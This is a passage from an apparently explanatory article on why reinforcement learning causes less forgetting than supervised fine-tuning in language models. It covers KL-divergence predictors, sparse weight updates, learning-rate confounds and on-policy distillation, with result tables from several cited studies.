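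RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no change on the old ones. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses. Increasing model size to as many as 14 billion weights did not improve SFT's trade-off between learning and forgetting on the chemistry task. The researchers compared how models with similar accuracy internally represented unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement as in the base model, the RL model's representations scored 0.94 and the SFT model's scored 0.56.

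Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measure that predicts forgetting, using a small network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one, so the network could solve the task in many ways, some much closer to its original behaviour than others. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

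The researchers also calculated which correct labels would move the network least, and used those labels for SFT. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained with RL. SFT can therefore cause as little forgetting as RL, or less, if its training answers are close enough to what the model would already write.

### Why on-policy training stays close

The *RL's Razor* argument starts from the set $S$ of correct responses to a prompt. The base model gives these responses a total probability of $\pi_0(S)$. Among all models that give only correct responses, the closest one keeps the base model's relative preferences within $S$ and drops everything else. Its distance is

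$$\min_{q}\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=-\log \pi_0(S)$$

Sampling from the base model and discarding wrong responses produces exactly the distribution of the successful model closest to the base. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training also converges to this distribution, under assumptions that neural networks may not satisfy. Their proof uses a divergence weighted by the trained model's probabilities, while their best predictor of forgetting weights it by the base model's. However, both versions predicted forgetting well in the digit experiment.

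If the base model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the minimum distance is 1.4 nats, or 2 bits. A solution written by another model may be much further away, because it can use wording and steps that the base model would rarely choose. For Oskelby's registry code, $S$ contains only 7304, so the minimum is 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits, whichever method teaches it. RL's tendency to stay close to the base model is therefore an advantage for tasks with many correct responses, but it cannot reduce the minimum distance for an arbitrary fact.

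Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference in forgetting between SFT and RL in other models. They trained each model on one task and measured the average loss on the others, including mathematics and safety tests. A 70-billion-weight Llama model supplied correct responses for SFT, and RL used GRPO. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means an improvement:

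| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
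| Qwen2.5 7B, number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In three of the six cases, RL gained more than SFT and still forgot almost nothing, so less learning cannot explain RL's low forgetting in those cases. It could explain part of the difference in forgetting for instruction following, where SFT gained more.

Removing GRPO's drift penalty made little difference to forgetting in most cases. The source of the training text mattered more. SFT on correct responses from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but sampling new responses at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. Similarly, when Thinking Machines ran SFT on Qwen3-32B's own unfiltered responses, the model got worse at following instructions. The first update is zero on average, but each batch is a small sample, so it still shifts the weights slightly. After a few updates, the model has changed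 and the fixed responses no longer come from the current version.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting (a correlation of 0.52) than *RL's Razor* did. When they taught Llama 3.2 1B general knowledge, SFT on its own responses moved it less than SFT on the larger model's responses (39.3 against 48.4) but caused more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). KL seems better at separating RL from SFT than at ranking different kinds of SFT. In a simulation with simple probability curves, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

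### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after training. RL and preference methods such as DPO left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the weight matrices. When the researchers trained only those weights from the start, the model performed at least as well as when they trained all the weights.

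The type of loss was not the main reason some methods changed more weights than others. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which applies the SFT loss to the model's own correct answers, left 91% of weights unchanged in one model, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. These results agree with the evidence that training on familiar text changes a model less.

Weights appear unchanged after RL partly because of how computers store them. The models used a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so smaller updates are lost to rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated RL with 32-bit numbers, performance was the same but the updates were no longer sparse. The unchanged weights are therefore good evidence that RL's updates are small, but weak evidence that RL works through a separate small network.

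The rank of the update is no better a measure of what the model learned. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates in four models had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, although rank-1 adapters have matched full RL training elsewhere. Small, scattered changes can give a matrix full rank even if most of them do nothing useful. Jin, Lv and colleagues found in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) that SFT and RL rotated the main directions in the weight matrices in nearly the same way, although they had opposite effects on performance under unfamiliar rules.

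### Whether SFT had the wrong settings

Bansal and colleagues trained their 1-billion-weight model on mathematics, then tested it on six general benchmarks to measure retention. SFT reduced the scores by 4 to 8 points on average, whether it used one written solution per problem or all of them. RL left them about the same. In copies of the model pretrained on at least 10 billion tokens, RL also beat SFT with one solution per problem on school mathematics when each model had a single attempt, so RL did not preserve the general scores simply by teaching the model less.

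However, SFT used a learning rate 40 times higher than RL ($4\times10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$), and RL had a small penalty on drift. The two losses may need different rates, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the loss from the effect of larger updates.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) makes this objection more generally, arguing that SFT causes far less forgetting than researchers think. Some earlier comparisons used a fixed recipe or chose the learning rate by new-task performance alone. The paper cites a 2026 result by Lin and colleagues in which lower learning rates reduced damage to general abilities while new-task performance stayed comparable.

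This weakens the case for a large, unavoidable difference between the methods. In its language-model experiments, *RL's Razor* tried five learning rates for SFT, but none below $10^{-5}$. Chen and colleagues tested a rate ten times lower than their usual one for SFT on the model's own responses. The model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. A fair comparison would tune both methods for the least forgetting at a fixed new-task score.

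How much a model forgets in SFT also depends on the teacher that wrote the training responses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model of similar size, whose outputs were probably more like the teacher's. The Qwen student outperformed the RL-trained models on a set of difficult science questions outside its training.

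RL's retention can also come with slower learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the methods on science questions and found that SFT learned the task faster than RL but disrupted more of the model's internal circuits. A comparison after the same number of updates would therefore favour RL on retention partly because RL had learned less by then.

### What RL forgets about its own task

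Tests on unrelated benchmarks miss another kind of forgetting, in which a model loses the ability to solve problems from the task it is training on. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) express the change in average accuracy as attained gain minus unrecovered loss. The attained gain is the rise from each problem's starting success rate to its best rate so far, and the unrecovered loss is the fall from that best rate to the current one.

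RL can cause such losses even when the set of training problems stays fixed. Once a model solves a problem every time, GRPO gets no gradient from it, so the updates come from other problems and may damage the model's ability to solve that one. To isolate the effect of this shifting focus, the researchers ran SFT on successful responses saved from RL runs, once in their original order and once shuffled.

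For Llama 3.2 3B on programming, training on the responses in their original order produced an attained gain of 41.8 points and an unrecovered loss of 12.4. Shuffling the same responses lowered the gain to 37.5 points but also cut the loss to 4.3, so the model finished with higher accuracy. In five of six experiments, the original order also gave a lower pass@64 than the shuffled order. This forgetting may contribute to the fall in pass@k that often follows RL. Mixing earlier successes into RL training reduced the forgetting and improved pass@k at large $k$.

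### Adding facts and restoring behaviour

On-policy training moves a model less, but it can't easily teach facts that the model would almost never guess. To get around this, Thinking Machines combined two methods when it tried to add knowledge from internal company documents to Qwen3-8B, which was already good at following instructions.

Training on documents alone raised the model's score on questions about the company but badly damaged its instruction following. The developers then replaced 30% of the training data with general chat prompts answered by Qwen3-8B itself. This prevented most of the damage, but the model learned less about the company. No mixture fully preserved instruction following. With LoRA, the model learned less and still forgot.

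The last stage trained the model with on-policy distillation on general chat prompts. The teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on the documents.

| Stage | Company questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

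Distillation has to come after the document training because it can repair only damage that has already happened. Before that training, the student and teacher were the same model, so distilling first would have changed almost nothing, and the documents would still have damaged instruction following.

The choice of prompts probably matters as well. The distillation prompts had nothing to do with the company, so the teacher's outputs were unlikely to push the student away from its new facts. By contrast, in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment, an RL-trained model lost all its gains when the teacher was its own earlier version.

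The company score also rose from 36% to 41% during distillation, although the teacher could not have supplied the answers. If the rise was not chance, the student had stored facts that it could not state reliably until its ability to answer questions recovered.

Some abilities that seem forgotten may still be in the model. After SFT on number puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 in Chen and colleagues' conversation comparisons fell from 41.6% to 0%. It seems unlikely that the model lost everything it knew about conversation. It may instead have started treating every request like a puzzle.

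Jin and colleagues tested whether a model could recover lost ability with a reward instead of a teacher. They trained a Llama model on a card game and tested it with different card values. Its success rate under the changed rules reached 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end, and rose to 15.4% after RL. Because a reward supplies little information, much of the ability was probably still latent after SFT. When SFT continued for too long, however, RL recovered only part of the loss.
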